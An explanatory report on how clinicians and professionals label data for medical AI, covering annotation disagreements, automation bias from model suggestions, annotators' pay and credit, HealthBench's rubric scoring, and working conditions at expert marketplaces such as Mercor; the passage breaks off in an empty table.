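One of the junior doctors classified heart tracings by whether they showed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The doctor kept the tracing on one screen and reference material on the other, zoomed in on uncertain cases, and sometimes asked colleagues. If all three had different opinions, the doctor recorded that nobody could judge the tracing, which made it "useless" for the project.

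Discarding the tracing is more honest than picking one of the three opinions at random, but it makes the dataset easier than the hospital's real work, which will still include patients with ambiguous tracings. If the test data contains only tracings that doctors could agree on, the model's score doesn't measure how it handles the rest. Keeping the tracing with all three opinions would at least let developers check whether the model's prediction is also uncertain.

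### Where to draw the line

Whether something gets a label can depend on a threshold. One junior doctor was preparing data for a model that predicts complications after major surgery. Doctors grade these complications from 1, for a small deviation such as severe nausea, to 5, for death. A small infected wound might be grade 2, and grade 3 means the patient needed an intervention. The project used only complications from about grade 3 upwards, because milder ones are very common and less useful for predicting severe ones. A patient with an infected wound may therefore get the same label as one who recovered perfectly.

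Other thresholds apply to single pixels. Annotators of coronary images drew the edge of a fatty deposit where the picture changed most sharply from light to dark. One of them was still unsure exactly where to draw some edges, but thought this mattered less than missing a whole structure.

Annotators also had to decide when the dataset as a whole was good enough. The researcher who marked calcium would accept one or two wrong labels in 600 scans but thought 20 would be really bad. A member of the coronary team reasoned that the team had labelled the data correctly because its model often performed well on that data. This is a weak test, because a model also learns consistent labelling mistakes. If everyone on the team draws the deposits slightly too large, the model will too, and it will still score well when compared with the team's labels.

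### Half an hour per frame

The coronary images came from optical coherence tomography, which uses light to take pictures from inside an artery. Outlining everything in one frame took one researcher an hour at first and later about half an hour, so the team had annotated only 2% of its data.

A member of the team outlined 600 images from scratch. If each was a single frame, the work would have taken 300 hours even at the faster speed. The team then trained a model on the outlines and found that its predictions needed only small corrections. Correcting predictions saves a great deal of time, but one person's habits in the first 600 images can spread to all the later ones.

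Several annotators recorded their doubts. The coronary team had a spreadsheet, the "holy Excel", that listed moments when someone had been unsure where to draw a line. The researcher who marked calcium noted which scans an expert should review and which labels had changed. The doctors working on an intensive-care database wrote their agreements into a procedure that everyone could consult.

These files record which labels were doubtful and why, information that ImageNet's finished collection lacks. Luitse and Blanke don't follow the files to a published dataset, but an earlier study, *Assessing the documentation of publicly available medical image and signal datasets* (Galanty, Luitse and colleagues, 2024), gives some idea of what usually happens. It reviewed 37 public datasets of scans, eye photographs and heart tracings. Only 26% of those with annotations came with a specific annotation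 protocol, and 40% explained how annotators had reached a consensus. The documentation mentioned possible annotation errors for 7 of the 20 image datasets and 1 of the 17 heart-tracing datasets. Most users of public medical data therefore probably never see anything like the holy Excel.

### Before the first label

The Dutch AI researchers could often make up their own rules because they were both annotator and requester. In larger projects, other people decide much of the answer before a doctor opens the first image. Zając's Copenhagen doctoral thesis, *It Takes a Village to Raise Clinical AI* (2024), examines this earlier stage in three health-technology organisations. Zając and four colleagues first published the study as *Ground Truth Or Dare* (2023).

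They identified five influences on the list of labels: data-protection rules, the places where the data comes from and where the product will be used, commercial pressure, misunderstandings between professions, and the practical limits of labelling. The most detailed example is a project to build software that picks out urgent chest X-rays. Its data came from one northern European country, and the first list of labels missed conditions that mattered in other countries where the software was meant to be used. Radiologists in an East African country helped correct the list.

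The budget limited the number of images, and therefore the number of labels, since each label needs enough examples. A data scientist on the project said a competitor worked at a "completely different" scale, with more than 100 radiologists who had labelled 800,000 images for 127 findings, three radiologists to each image.

Privacy rules had removed the links between a patient's successive X-rays. The data scientists also withheld the patient's background, because they thought it might bias the radiologists. A senior radiologist compared this to showing a surgeon a patient's scars and asking which operation had left them. Some radiologists made up a background for the patient so they could work as usual.

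The radiologists also had to put each patient's general state into one of three categories from a single X-ray, which they don't normally do. One assumed the worst possible situation, and another said it was "mostly a gut feeling". Their labels look alike even though the two were answering different questions.

The data scientists withheld information because a radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever may see pneumonia in a faint shadow, and the model will have only the image. This is a good argument if the aim is to measure what people can see in an image, but labels meant to teach the model what was wrong with the patient should use all the information the hospital has.

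### Choosing whom to believe

Many developers take labels from hospital records instead of commissioning them. For *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, Högberg (2025) interviewed 15 researchers in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands who were developing medical AI. Most were computer scientists who couldn't check a diagnosis themselves. One, Johan (a pseudonym), trained models to find anomalies in ultrasound images and had to assume that doctors had recorded whatever they found.

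Niclas, who worked on predicting breast cancer, mentioned studies in which one hospital was up to four times as accurate as another. His team therefore preferred university hospitals, which it expected to have better labels. This choice could also make the patients and equipment in the data less typical. Another researcher worried that a model trained on one hospital's images might recognise tumours only in images from machines by the same manufacturer.

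Niclas's team also trusted a radiologist's reading on the day of the scan less than what had happened to the patient five years later. *Position* (2026), a paper that cites Högberg's work, argues that every ground truth is a human construction. That is true even here, since people had to choose the five-year interval and diagnose the cancer. But the later diagnosis can show that everyone who read the original scan was wrong, which another opinion on the same scan can't do.

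The remark in Högberg's title came from Aksel, who was looking for risk factors in health records. Aksel defended using synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real records. Aksel argued that because the real ground truth was "muddy anyway", a few flaws in the synthetic data didn't matter as long as it was realistic for a large population.

This works if the errors are random and roughly cancel out, but not if they are systematic. Another participant observed that hospitals rarely fail to record a heart attack but often fail to record unmedicated type 2 diabetes. A model trained on such records would partly learn who gets diagnosed, and a larger dataset would have the same gap.

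### Six people read 200 reports

If specialists are scarce, it matters how much worse other annotators are. Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2023) tested this in Copenhagen in *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports*. Six people with different training labelled the same 200 written reports without seeing the X-rays. They marked both positive findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and negative ones, such as a statement that there was none. Three radiologists with at least 14 years of specialised training also labelled the reports, and the labels that at least two of them used formed the "gold standard".

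Li and colleagues compared each annotator with this standard using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of times a label appears in both the annotator's work and the standard, and TN is the number of times it appears in neither. FP is the number of times it appears only in the annotator's work, and FN is the number of times it appears only in the standard. Suppose the experts apply a label to 10 of 100 reports and an annotator applies it to 12, including 8 of those 10. Then TP is 8, FP is 4, FN is 2 and TN is 86, which gives a score of 680 / 975, or about 0.70. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

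| Annotator | Positive findings | Negative findings | Seconds per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 6 years' experience | 0.77 | 0.92 | 98 |
| Radiologist, 2 years | 0.71 | 0.88 | 76 |
| Medical student, final year | 0.71 | 0.88 | 146 |
| Radiographer, 3 years | 0.65 | 0.88 | 135 |
| Doctor from another specialty, 7 years | 0.64 | 0.77 | 99 |
| Radiographer, 15 years | 0.57 | 0.64 | 232 |

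The student did as well as the junior radiologist and better than the doctor from another specialty. Li and colleagues suggest that experienced staff have routines that favour efficiency and label only what they would normally find relevant. The doctor's time fits this explanation, but the experienced radiographer was the slowest. With only one person at each level, the differences may simply reflect these six individuals.

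A safer conclusion is that training in a different medical field doesn't guarantee good labels. The study also gives some support to voting. When at least four of the six annotators had to agree on a label, 122 labels had no match in the experts' set, compared with 201 to 234 for individual annotators. But the vote also matched fewer of the experts' labels than the best annotator did.

The agreement concerns only what the reports meant. If the radiologist who wrote a report had missed a tumour, all nine readers could agree and the label would still be wrong. The study also isn't fully independent of Zając's work, since several of its authors had published with Zając on AI for chest X-rays.

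### A language model goes first

Three of the junior doctors in the Dutch study were labelling the columns of hospital databases for a national intensive-care database. The columns need labels because hospitals record the same measurement under different names. *Respiratory physiology after resupination following prone ventilation to predict 28-day mortality* describes how this worked in an earlier Dutch database with records from 25 hospitals. The database's builders mapped the hospitals' variables to 942 clinical terms, resolving differences in names by hand. Various temperature readings, for example, became a single "temperature".

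The newer project had 73,334 variables to map. A language model suggests the best match for each one, and a doctoral researcher chooses a standard term. A second researcher then approves or rejects the choice. If the two researchers disagree, they discuss it, and if that fails they ask an intensive-care doctor at the hospital the variable came from.

One member of the group expected to map a batch of 60,000 within about three weeks, and guessed that doing it by hand in a spreadsheet would be 100 times slower. At that rate the batch would take almost six years, so the project might not be possible without the model.

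This pace leaves little time to check uncertain matches, however. If two people each looked at all 60,000 variables over 15 eight-hour days, they would have about seven seconds per variable. That is hardly enough to find out whether a blood pressure reading came from a cuff on the arm or a tube in an artery, although many matches are probably obvious and more people may share the work.

The second researcher reviews the first researcher's choice rather than choosing independently, and the intensive-care doctor sees only the cases the two can't resolve. If both researchers accept a plausible but wrong suggestion, nobody at the original hospital will be asked about it.

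### Do suggestions steer the checkers?

Luitse and Blanke argue that the model's suggestions steer the group's decisions, but didn't measure the effect. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowd workers leaned towards a language model's suggestions, and left open whether specialists would do so less. Medical studies suggest that specialists often do too.

Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues (2026), in *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, had three senior eye specialists mark signs of diabetic eye disease in 51 photographs. Of the lesions, 38% were noticed by only one specialist. Some marks turned out to be on specks of dust on the camera lens, and many were exactly as wide as the labelling tool's default brush. On average, the area that both specialists in a pair marked was 16% of the area that either marked.

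When annotators corrected a model's outlines instead, this overlap rose to 71%, and more than 90% of the lesions came directly from the model. The comparison is rough, because the second round used only 16 of the photographs and two of its three annotators were new and more junior. Still, much of the agreement must come from starting with the same outlines.

A randomised experiment separates agreement from accuracy more clearly. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 17 clinical research staff label the side effects of cancer drugs in patients' notes, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions cut the median time per note from about seven minutes to four. Agreement on the severity of current side effects rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85 on a chance-corrected score similar to kappa.

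Accuracy improved much less than agreement. The odds that an answer completely matched the experts' labels rose by 45%, but the overall accuracy of the severity grades didn't change significantly. A team that measured quality by agreement would have concluded that its grades had improved greatly.

Wrong suggestions can make experts much less accurate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms strongly influenced inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones, though the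 study had only nine readers. Both studies concern diagnosis from scans, and matches between variable names may be easier to check.

The study *Digital Registrar* provides evidence on the other side. Two pathologists normally corrected a language model's draft when they labelled cancer reports. To test whether the drafts influenced them, they labelled 196 cases again without drafts. Their agreement hardly changed, and 72 of 93 comparisons were exactly the same. They may have remembered some of the cases, but the result suggests that experts with clear categories can check a draft without simply accepting it.

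The form of the question probably matters too. For the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), 17 radiologists reviewed chest X-rays alongside labels that a language model had extracted from the original reports. They chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree", with instructions to choose "Agree Mostly" if the labels were plausible, even when a finding was open to interpretation. Three radiologists reviewed each X-ray without seeing one another's answers, which is a stronger check than the Dutch database's. But all three saw the same suggested labels, and a radiologist can find a label plausible without having thought of it independently.

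The Dutch group could easily copy the pathologists' test by hiding the suggestions for a few hundred of its 73,334 variables, having two researchers map them separately, and counting how often they chose a different term.

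## Intensive-care notes and an eye hospital in China: which clinicians annotate and what they receive

The Dutch annotators were doctoral researchers, so labelling was part of their own research. Practising doctors have less reason and less time to label. A team at Trinity College Dublin recruited 15 clinicians over two years to label intensive-care notes, and ten of them quit.

### Three hundred notes in 15 months

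*Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* (Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues, 2026) tests which software best recognises whether the writer of a note thought the patient was getting better or worse. Doctors and nurses at a Boston hospital wrote the notes between 2001 and 2012. Annotators recorded whether the writer of each note believed the patient was improving, deteriorating or doing neither, or whether the note gave no sign of an opinion. They also copied out the passages on which they based their answer.

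The recruits had to complete a training course before they could read the notes, which come from the MIMIC-III database and no longer identify the patients. They then had to read 300 notes in full, following the history of patients they couldn't examine and judging what the writer of each note had thought about it. Nagoor and colleagues write that the ten who left were interested, but found the course and the labelling too much on top of their clinical work.

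Those who finished took eight weeks on average, and the whole process took about 15 months. Even if the five had worked one after another, the labelling would have taken only about nine months, so some of the time presumably went on finding people and getting them access. The team had planned the 300 notes as a pilot for a larger set, but made them the final set after seeing how hard the work was.

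The doctors often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two annotators, was 0.19. The team kept as ground truth only the 110 notes on which at least four of the five doctors agreed, including 32 on which all five did. It excluded the rest, nearly two thirds of the notes, after the doctors had made 1,500 judgements in total.

The doctors' labels were still useful, because without them the team would probably not have noticed a flaw in its automatic labelling. It had trained its models on more than 20,000 other notes, using a rule based on dates. The rule labelled notes negative if they were written just after admission or shortly before death, and positive if they were written shortly before discharge. The doctors' labels matched the rule for all 33 notes from shortly before discharge and nine of the ten from shortly before death, but for only five of the 12 from just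 after admission. Some of those newly admitted patients were already recovering fast.

The small size of the set is a bigger problem for the main result. The models' headline accuracy of 82% is based on only 17 physicians' notes with unanimous labels, so each note accounts for about six points of the score.

### What the five doctors received

The annotators were two consultants (senior specialists) and three intensive-care registrars (less senior hospital doctors). Nagoor and colleagues don't mention any payment, and the doctors probably became authors instead. Four of the article's nine authors had published an earlier paper on the subject in 2024, which leaves five new authors, the same as the number of annotators. The affiliations also include intensive-care units in Dublin and Marseille. This is only an inference from the author lists, and some of the five may have joined for other reasons.

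A person who builds a dataset can earn a degree with it. *Clinical Sentiment Classification on Intensive Care Unit Clinical Notes*, a Trinity thesis that appears to come from the same project, lists the clinicians' labels among its contributions.

### Six students in three minutes

An elite eye hospital in China found annotators easily because it used students. One trainee doctor there described asking a chat group of two or three hundred undergraduates for six people and getting six replies within about three minutes.

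In *Decoupled learning among medical trainees and artificial intelligence*, Spencer gives the eye hospital in China the pseudonym "Southern Eye Hospital". Between September 2019 and September 2020, Spencer spent 1,043 hours there, interviewed 41 people and followed nine projects. Each project aimed to detect eye diseases using images and records the hospital already had.

Senior doctors had no time to sort hundreds of thousands of images, so they passed the labelling to trainees (postgraduate students and residents). The trainees hired between two and 20 undergraduates per project and paid them, though Spencer doesn't give the rate. One team of five spent 18 months on 1,000 videos, or three million frames. That is about 1,100 frames per person per day, counting weekends as workdays, so they can hardly have studied each frame separately.

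The undergraduates had not yet taken clinical courses. On one project they got at most 40% of their first 500 images completely right. After three rounds of training they typically reached about 80%, but the trainees wanted at least 90% and had to correct the rest themselves. One trainee, who received the students' work every weekend, recalled thinking, "Ah! My weekend is over."

On that first project, two students labelled each image and the trainee checked only the ones they disagreed on, so the trainee would miss any mistake both students made. Students tended to confuse the white deposits that leaking blood vessels leave in diabetic eyes with flaws in the picture, an error two beginners could easily share.

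### What the trainees learned from labelling

The trainees had to read textbooks and question senior doctors before they could teach anyone else, and they felt that the first hundred or so images taught them a lot. For a rare disease, a hundred images could be several times more cases than most doctors see in a career. The trainees learned less and less from later images. One who had just finished a project of 4,000 images called the job "very boring" and repeated a joke that AI is only as intelligent as the human work behind it. The joke plays on the Chinese term for AI, which can also mean "manual labour intelligence".

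Time in the AI department counted as a clinical rotation, so trainees labelled images when they would otherwise have been seeing patients. Spencer reports that the trainees matched specialists at labelling images but then couldn't diagnose the same diseases in the clinic. Spencer calls this "decoupled learning" and compares it to overfitting, in which a model learns its training data so closely that it does badly on new data.

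An image can only suggest glaucoma to a doctor labelling it, whereas a doctor in the clinic can call the patient back and measure the pressure in the eye. Labelling also favours speed and allows for some errors. A trainee who had never worked in the AI department told Spencer about a patient whose problem nobody had explained in many visits. Because the trainee was still slow and examined everything, they found something like sand in the patient's cornea. Labelling also doesn't prepare anyone to tell parents that their child has cancer and must lose an eye.

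The evidence that labelling itself harmed the trainees is fairly weak. Spencer didn't measure how accurately they diagnosed patients, and the trainees quoted talk more about distressing conversations and missing tests than about wrong diagnoses. The trainees had also spent less time in the clinic than their classmates, which could explain their difficulties even if the labelling did no harm. Spencer suggests sharing the work among more trainees, so that each stops while still learning something. That would help under either explanation, because everyone would get back to patients sooner.

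### Labelling after the launch

Clinicians' data work continues after a hospital starts using a model. Ulloa and colleagues (2022), in *Invisible clinical labor driving the successful integration of AI in healthcare*, describe a tool that lists patients whose heart failure may have reached an advanced stage. A doctor training as a cardiologist labelled the patients used to test it. Once the tool was in use, a nurse recorded the correct label for each patient, and the team used these labels to keep measuring the tool's accuracy.

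Nurses also caught the tool's mistakes. It classed one patient as having the most advanced stage after five hospital stays, but the patient had been hospitalised for Covid and had recovered. When the tool was right, a nurse had to find the patient's doctor, explain the risk and arrange an appointment. The team had considered automating more of this, but legal and compliance rules prevented it. As in Star and Strauss's example, colleagues see these nurses but little of their work.

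Ulloa and colleagues call for detailed documentation of this labour, including its steps and how teams are organised. They argue that it would help people value the work and save other hospitals from starting over. The benefit to other hospitals seems more certain. A nurse could use a record of extra tasks to argue for more staff, but a manager could still refuse. The article draws on three projects and doesn't count the hours that clinicians spent on them. Documentation would also add to the work, which may be why the researchers want easier ways to document it.

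### Three ways to describe annotators' terms

Three AI papers show how much these descriptions vary. *MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people and software can spot small factual errors, often a single word, in medical answers. *"Excuse me, may I say something..." CoLabScience, A Proactive AI Assistant* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that interrupts research discussions with suggestions, and annotators rated 100 simulated discussions. In *TheraAgent* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2026), physicians compared treatment plans by software and by doctors for 35 real cases.

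| | MEDFABRIC | CoLabScience | TheraAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Three people with biomedical training | One doctor, three PhD candidates, two master's students | Licensed physicians |
| Recruitment | Cold email | Not described; a co-author coordinated the work | Word of mouth |
| Pay | $50 an hour | Normal pay, nothing extra | Not mentioned |

The MEDFABRIC rate is half the $100 an hour that Cunningham gives for physicians who work for AI companies, but the annotators may not have been physicians. Kwok and colleagues call them "expert clinicians" in the abstract and people with "biomedical training" in the appendix, and they list the lack of licensed clinicians as a limitation. The annotators' qualifications matter because the experts did barely better than chance, and practising doctors might do better. Nobody can check those qualifications now, because the team discarded the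 annotators' identities after confirming their background.

Only one of the six "experts" in the CoLabScience paper was a doctor, and their institutions bore the cost. The paper doesn't report how many hours the rating took or whether anyone was relieved of other duties to do it. Wu and colleagues say that all six gave informed consent, but refusing may have been awkward if the co-author who coordinated them was also their supervisor.

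In the TheraAgent paper, "Participation was voluntary" means that the physicians could refuse or stop. Kwok and colleagues also call participation voluntary, and they paid $50 an hour, so the TheraAgent physicians may or may not have been paid. Their work was substantial, since scoring three plans on seven questions for all 35 cases takes 735 scores, before any side-by-side comparisons. They were recruited by word of mouth, so some may have known the developers, which could have biased their scores. They judged the plans blind, which reduces this risk.

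### Does labelling make someone an author?

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which has long set four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the design of the study or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data. They must also have helped to write or revise the article, approved the final version, and accepted responsibility for the work. The committee says journals should acknowledge contributors who meet only some of these conditions.

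Labelling 300 notes can reasonably count as acquiring or analysing data, but it can't meet the other three conditions for authorship. The annotator also has to work on the article, which usually requires an invitation from the research team. The committee says that people who contributed substantially to the research should have the chance to work on the article, so a team shouldn't exclude annotators by never showing them a draft. The Dublin doctors could qualify as authors, and so could an undergraduate who spent 18 months labelling videos. Someone who rated 100 short discussions probably contributed too little.

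Authorship helps annotators who want a research career. It also lets readers look up a named annotator's qualifications, which they can't do for the MEDFABRIC annotators.

The main argument against making annotators co-authors is that they would be less independent. An author benefits if the system does well, so a physician who is choosing between the system's treatment plan and a doctor's shouldn't be one. Wu and colleagues stress that none of their annotators was a co-author. The objection is weaker for the Dublin dataset, because its annotators labelled notes and did not judge the models' answers. An acknowledgement gives people who evaluate a finished system some credit without the same stake in the result, but it probably counts for much less in a job application.

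### Paying in money or in hours

The Dublin recruits lacked time, and neither credit nor money gives a doctor more of it. The sums involved are modest, though. If each note took ten minutes, which is only a guess, each annotator would spend 50 hours on 300 notes. At $50 an hour, five annotators would cost $12,500, or about $114 for each of the 110 notes that became ground truth. Each doctor would receive $2,500, but a busy consultant might still prefer the free time.

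Protected time, in which a hospital releases staff from other duties, deals with the shortage directly, but the hospital must then pay for cover or let patients wait longer. Labelling during normal working hours, as in the CoLabScience project, counts as protected time only if the employer reduces the annotators' other work. The trainees at Southern Eye Hospital did have protected time, because labelling replaced a clinical rotation, but they missed out on experience of treating patients.

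## HealthBench and the expert marketplaces: professionals hired to train language models

For HealthBench (2025), a test of how well language models answer health questions, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians, who wrote the rubrics for grading the answers. Writing rubrics has since become a business. Expert marketplaces such as Mercor hire thousands of professionals to write down what good work in their field looks like, and AI developers use the results to train models.

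### Ten criteria for every conversation

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, on subjects from chest pain to routine check-ups. Each ends with a question from the user that the model has to answer. According to TechRound, physicians wrote 48,562 criteria in total, which is nearly ten per conversation and about 185 per physician if they shared the writing evenly.

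*HealthBench* reports that its physicians cover 26 specialties and have practised in 60 countries, which leaves only four or five doctors per country on average. A group that small can point out obvious local differences, such as which diseases are common, but it can't represent a whole country's doctors on questions where those doctors disagree.

The physicians also helped define what the test measures, and OpenAI used their judgements to check the grading. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria each answer meets, because doctors couldn't read thousands of new answers every time a developer released a model. Comparing GPT-4.1's grades with physicians' grades shows whether they roughly agree, but not which physician is right when two disagree about whether an answer explains a risk clearly enough.

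Nigam Shah, who works on another medical benchmark, told Fierce Healthcare that grading against physicians' criteria was "a very good way to do such evaluations" (*OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). Many earlier tests used medical exam questions, which a model can do well on without having to notice that a user needs emergency care.

### What a point is worth

A criterion can be worth up to ten points, or carry a penalty if it describes something harmful. The score is the points an answer collects, divided by the most it could have collected:

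score = (points for criteria met − penalties) / (sum of all positive points)

Suppose a user writes that their chest has felt tight since the morning and asks what to take for it. An invented rubric for this question has three criteria, and two models answer:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency help now | +7 | Yes | No |
| Asks about other symptoms and medicines | +5 | No | Yes |
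| States a diagnosis as certain | −6 | Yes | No |
| Total, out of 12 | | 1 | 5 |

Answer A tells the user they are having a heart attack and should call an ambulance. It scores 1/12, or 0.08. Answer B asks some sensible questions but never mentions an ambulance. It scores 0.42, even though most people with a tight chest would be better off with A.

With a penalty of 2 instead of 6, the answers would tie, and with a penalty of 1, A would win. A doctor who has seen many patients frightened by a wrong diagnosis might choose the 6, while one who has seen people arrive at hospital too late would probably choose the 1. They disagree about which failure is worse, and neither has made a medical error. The final score reflects only one of their opinions and doesn't show that they disagreed.

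Averaging over 5,000 conversations reduces the effect of odd weights if they favour different kinds of answers, but not the effect of a preference that most of the writers share. For example, if they tend to give points for mentioning things and seldom deduct any for length, long answers will score well throughout the test.

An average can also hide rare but dangerous failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the research, reports that the best models at the time had doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but that their scores dropped by a third in the worst case. These models were unreliable at recognising emergencies and asking for missing information.

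HealthBench is open, so anyone who dislikes the weights can change them and run the test again. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* is a ready-made version for this. But changing the weights doesn't add missing subjects. *MoveBench* (2026), which introduces a rubric-based test for sports and health coaching, objects that HealthBench and similar tests treat a model as a source of information. A coach has to adapt a plan to one person over a long period, and a model that answers single questions well could still be poor at this.

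### Why developers buy rubrics

In *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, the journalist Josh Dzieza explains how the market for rubrics arose. A model can learn to program by trial and error because software can check whether its code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write rubrics, detailed criteria that are used instead.

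Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this work. Some write rubrics, and others grade the rubrics or use them to grade chatbots. Some write the ideal answer, or explain each step towards it in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud. Workers also write "stumpers", requests designed to make the model fail, because developers sometimes want only problems that their models can't yet solve.

In the most elaborate projects, Mercor gives a team of lawyers, consultants or bankers email accounts and calendars at an imaginary company and asks them to act out a piece of business, such as a mining firm deciding whether to build data centres. The team may produce a hundred documents or more. One worker recalled doing this for 16 hours a day, several days in a row. Another team then uses the documents to write tasks that a model working inside the imaginary company fails to complete.

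Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match foreign engineers with technology firms, and switched to supplying training data when AI developers kept asking for it. By 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. Scale AI, which owns the platform Outlier, claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge AI advertises that its workers include Supreme Court litigators and musicians with platinum records. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) includes Turing among these companies and compares their sales pitch to Uber's.

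### Interviews with a machine

Katya (a pseudonym) had lost much of her work in content marketing to AI when she saw an advertisement for copywriting jobs. It led to a page where Mercor asked her to switch on her camera and talk to an AI interviewer called Melvin. She took it for a scam and closed the tab. A few weeks later, still unemployed, she went back. Melvin, a man's voice without a face, asked specific questions about her CV. She told Dzieza the conversation was odd but fairly pleasant.

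Applicants for medical work go through something similar. In Mozibox's *My AI Interview Experience for Mercor's Medical Role* (2025), a clinician describes being asked about a recent case and about how to write a rubric for a language model in their specialty. The AI interviewer asked intelligent follow-up questions, though it interrupted a few times. The human recruiter did worse, and couldn't say whether an advertisement for a "general practitioner" was open to other specialties.

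Mercor also approaches people directly. On 30 November 2026, the science writer John Horgan published an email inviting him to join the company's network of "generalists", who write prompts and reference answers and grade what models produce. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, Horgan (2026) called the offer a moral dilemma.

Successful applicants sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. Katya agreed at once. She joined several hundred people on Slack and wrote prompts, ideal answers and rubrics, each of which took hours. She enjoyed the work and said it felt like a real job.

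### "The client"

Nobody told Katya whose model she was training. Managers spoke only of "the client", and projects had code names. Workers who figure out who the client is are not allowed to tell anyone, even people on the same project. Under one Mercor agreement, they can say only that they provide expertise in their field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Some workers are so afraid of breaking these terms that they make up substitutes for the code names on public forums, such as "Poe" for a project called Raven.

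Clients have ordinary reasons for secrecy, since a rival could learn a good deal about an unreleased model from the tasks it fails. But secrecy also denies these workers most of the credit that Aya's volunteers received instead of pay. A screenwriter can't show a future employer the rubrics she wrote or name the company that uses them. If she thinks a criterion rewards bad writing, she can't raise it with the client, and nobody outside will ever see the rubric's weights.

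### Two days' notice of nothing

Katya's project stopped two days after she started, and several days later a manager announced that it was over. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. With its next offer, Mercor gave her 45 minutes to sign a contract and join an induction call on a Sunday evening. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

On that project, managers would announce that new tasks would arrive in half an hour, and everyone would rush to claim them before they ran out. Afterwards people asked politely for more hours, mentioning rent or a child's birthday. A later project resembled the one she had liked, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to make the model fail in the same amount of time. Nearly all of Dzieza's interviewees said that projects became more demanding and paid less as they went on.

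The screenwriter Fowler had a similar experience. In an essay that Longreads (2026) recommends, she describes how four platforms hired and dismissed her, always abruptly, on seven projects between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to warn people of changes to a project as early as it can. This may be true, since a marketplace can't promise more notice than its clients give it, but it leaves the people with the least savings bearing the risk that a client will change its mind.

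Chris, who used to write episodes of an unscripted television show, worked for Mercor, which tracked him with Insightful, a program that times people to the second and monitors their computer activity. Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive, and if he hadn't typed for a few minutes, a pop-up appeared to check whether he was working. Colleagues who complained that a task took too long were sometimes gone by the next day. Chris began switching Insightful off while he read the instructions, to look faster, and worked unpaid whenever he ran over the time limit.

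The companies say they need such software to pay people correctly and to catch anyone who uses AI. A client that pays for a professional's judgement has good reason to object if a chatbot supplied it. In September 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI.

The time limits also encourage the cheating that the software is supposed to catch. A retail specialist who wrote stumpers had her time limit for each task cut from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She switched off Insightful, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to stump them, and had another chatbot make the result sound human.

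### Hourly rates and what people earn

Reported pay rates come from advertisements, hiring companies and press reports, and they vary widely. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) puts the upper end of the market at $150 an hour or more.

| Worker | Hourly rate | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators in the Philippines | $15 | Hiring company's range, lowest | Cunningham |
| Copywriters | $45 and up | Advertisement | Dzieza |
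| Physicians | $100 | Hiring company's range, highest | Cunningham |
| Specialists in law, finance, coding and media | up to $150 and beyond | Press report | Bianet |
| Some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors | hundreds of dollars | Press report | Bloomberg Law |

These figures don't show what anyone actually earns. Suppose the retail specialist's task takes five hours, but the time limit is three and a half and the rate is $45 an hour. Someone who hides the extra time receives $157.50 for five hours' work, or $31.50 an hour. The client's cost per task has also fallen by more than half since the limit was eight hours, though the advertised rate hasn't changed.

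Gaps between projects matter more. A person who works 40 hours a week at $45 an hour for three months, then finds no more work, earns about $23,400 that year, less than the $31,200 from a steady full-time job at $15 an hour. Another screenwriter, Mimi, heard for five weeks in a row that her project was about to start.

The best evidence on earnings would be work logs that include unpaid time, like those Hara and colleagues collected on Mechanical Turk. No comparable logs seem to exist for the expert marketplaces. Dzieza's interviews show how people lose hours and income, but a sample of 30 people who agreed to talk to a journalist can't show how much a typical worker loses.

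Workers' right to pay for these hours depends on their legal status. Employees are generally entitled to pay for all the time they work, while independent contractors get what their contract provides. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes accusations of underpayment and wage theft across the industry, and follows a man in Brighton whom Outlier recruited shortly before he began a doctorate in literature. In the United States, workers have sued Scale AI and Surge AI, arguing that the companies wrongly treated them as contractors.

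### The complaints about Outlier

On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Each is on behalf of one Outlier worker. According to noyb's announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), more than 900,000 people are on the platform.

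| Subject | Allegation | Scale AI's position |
|---|---|---|
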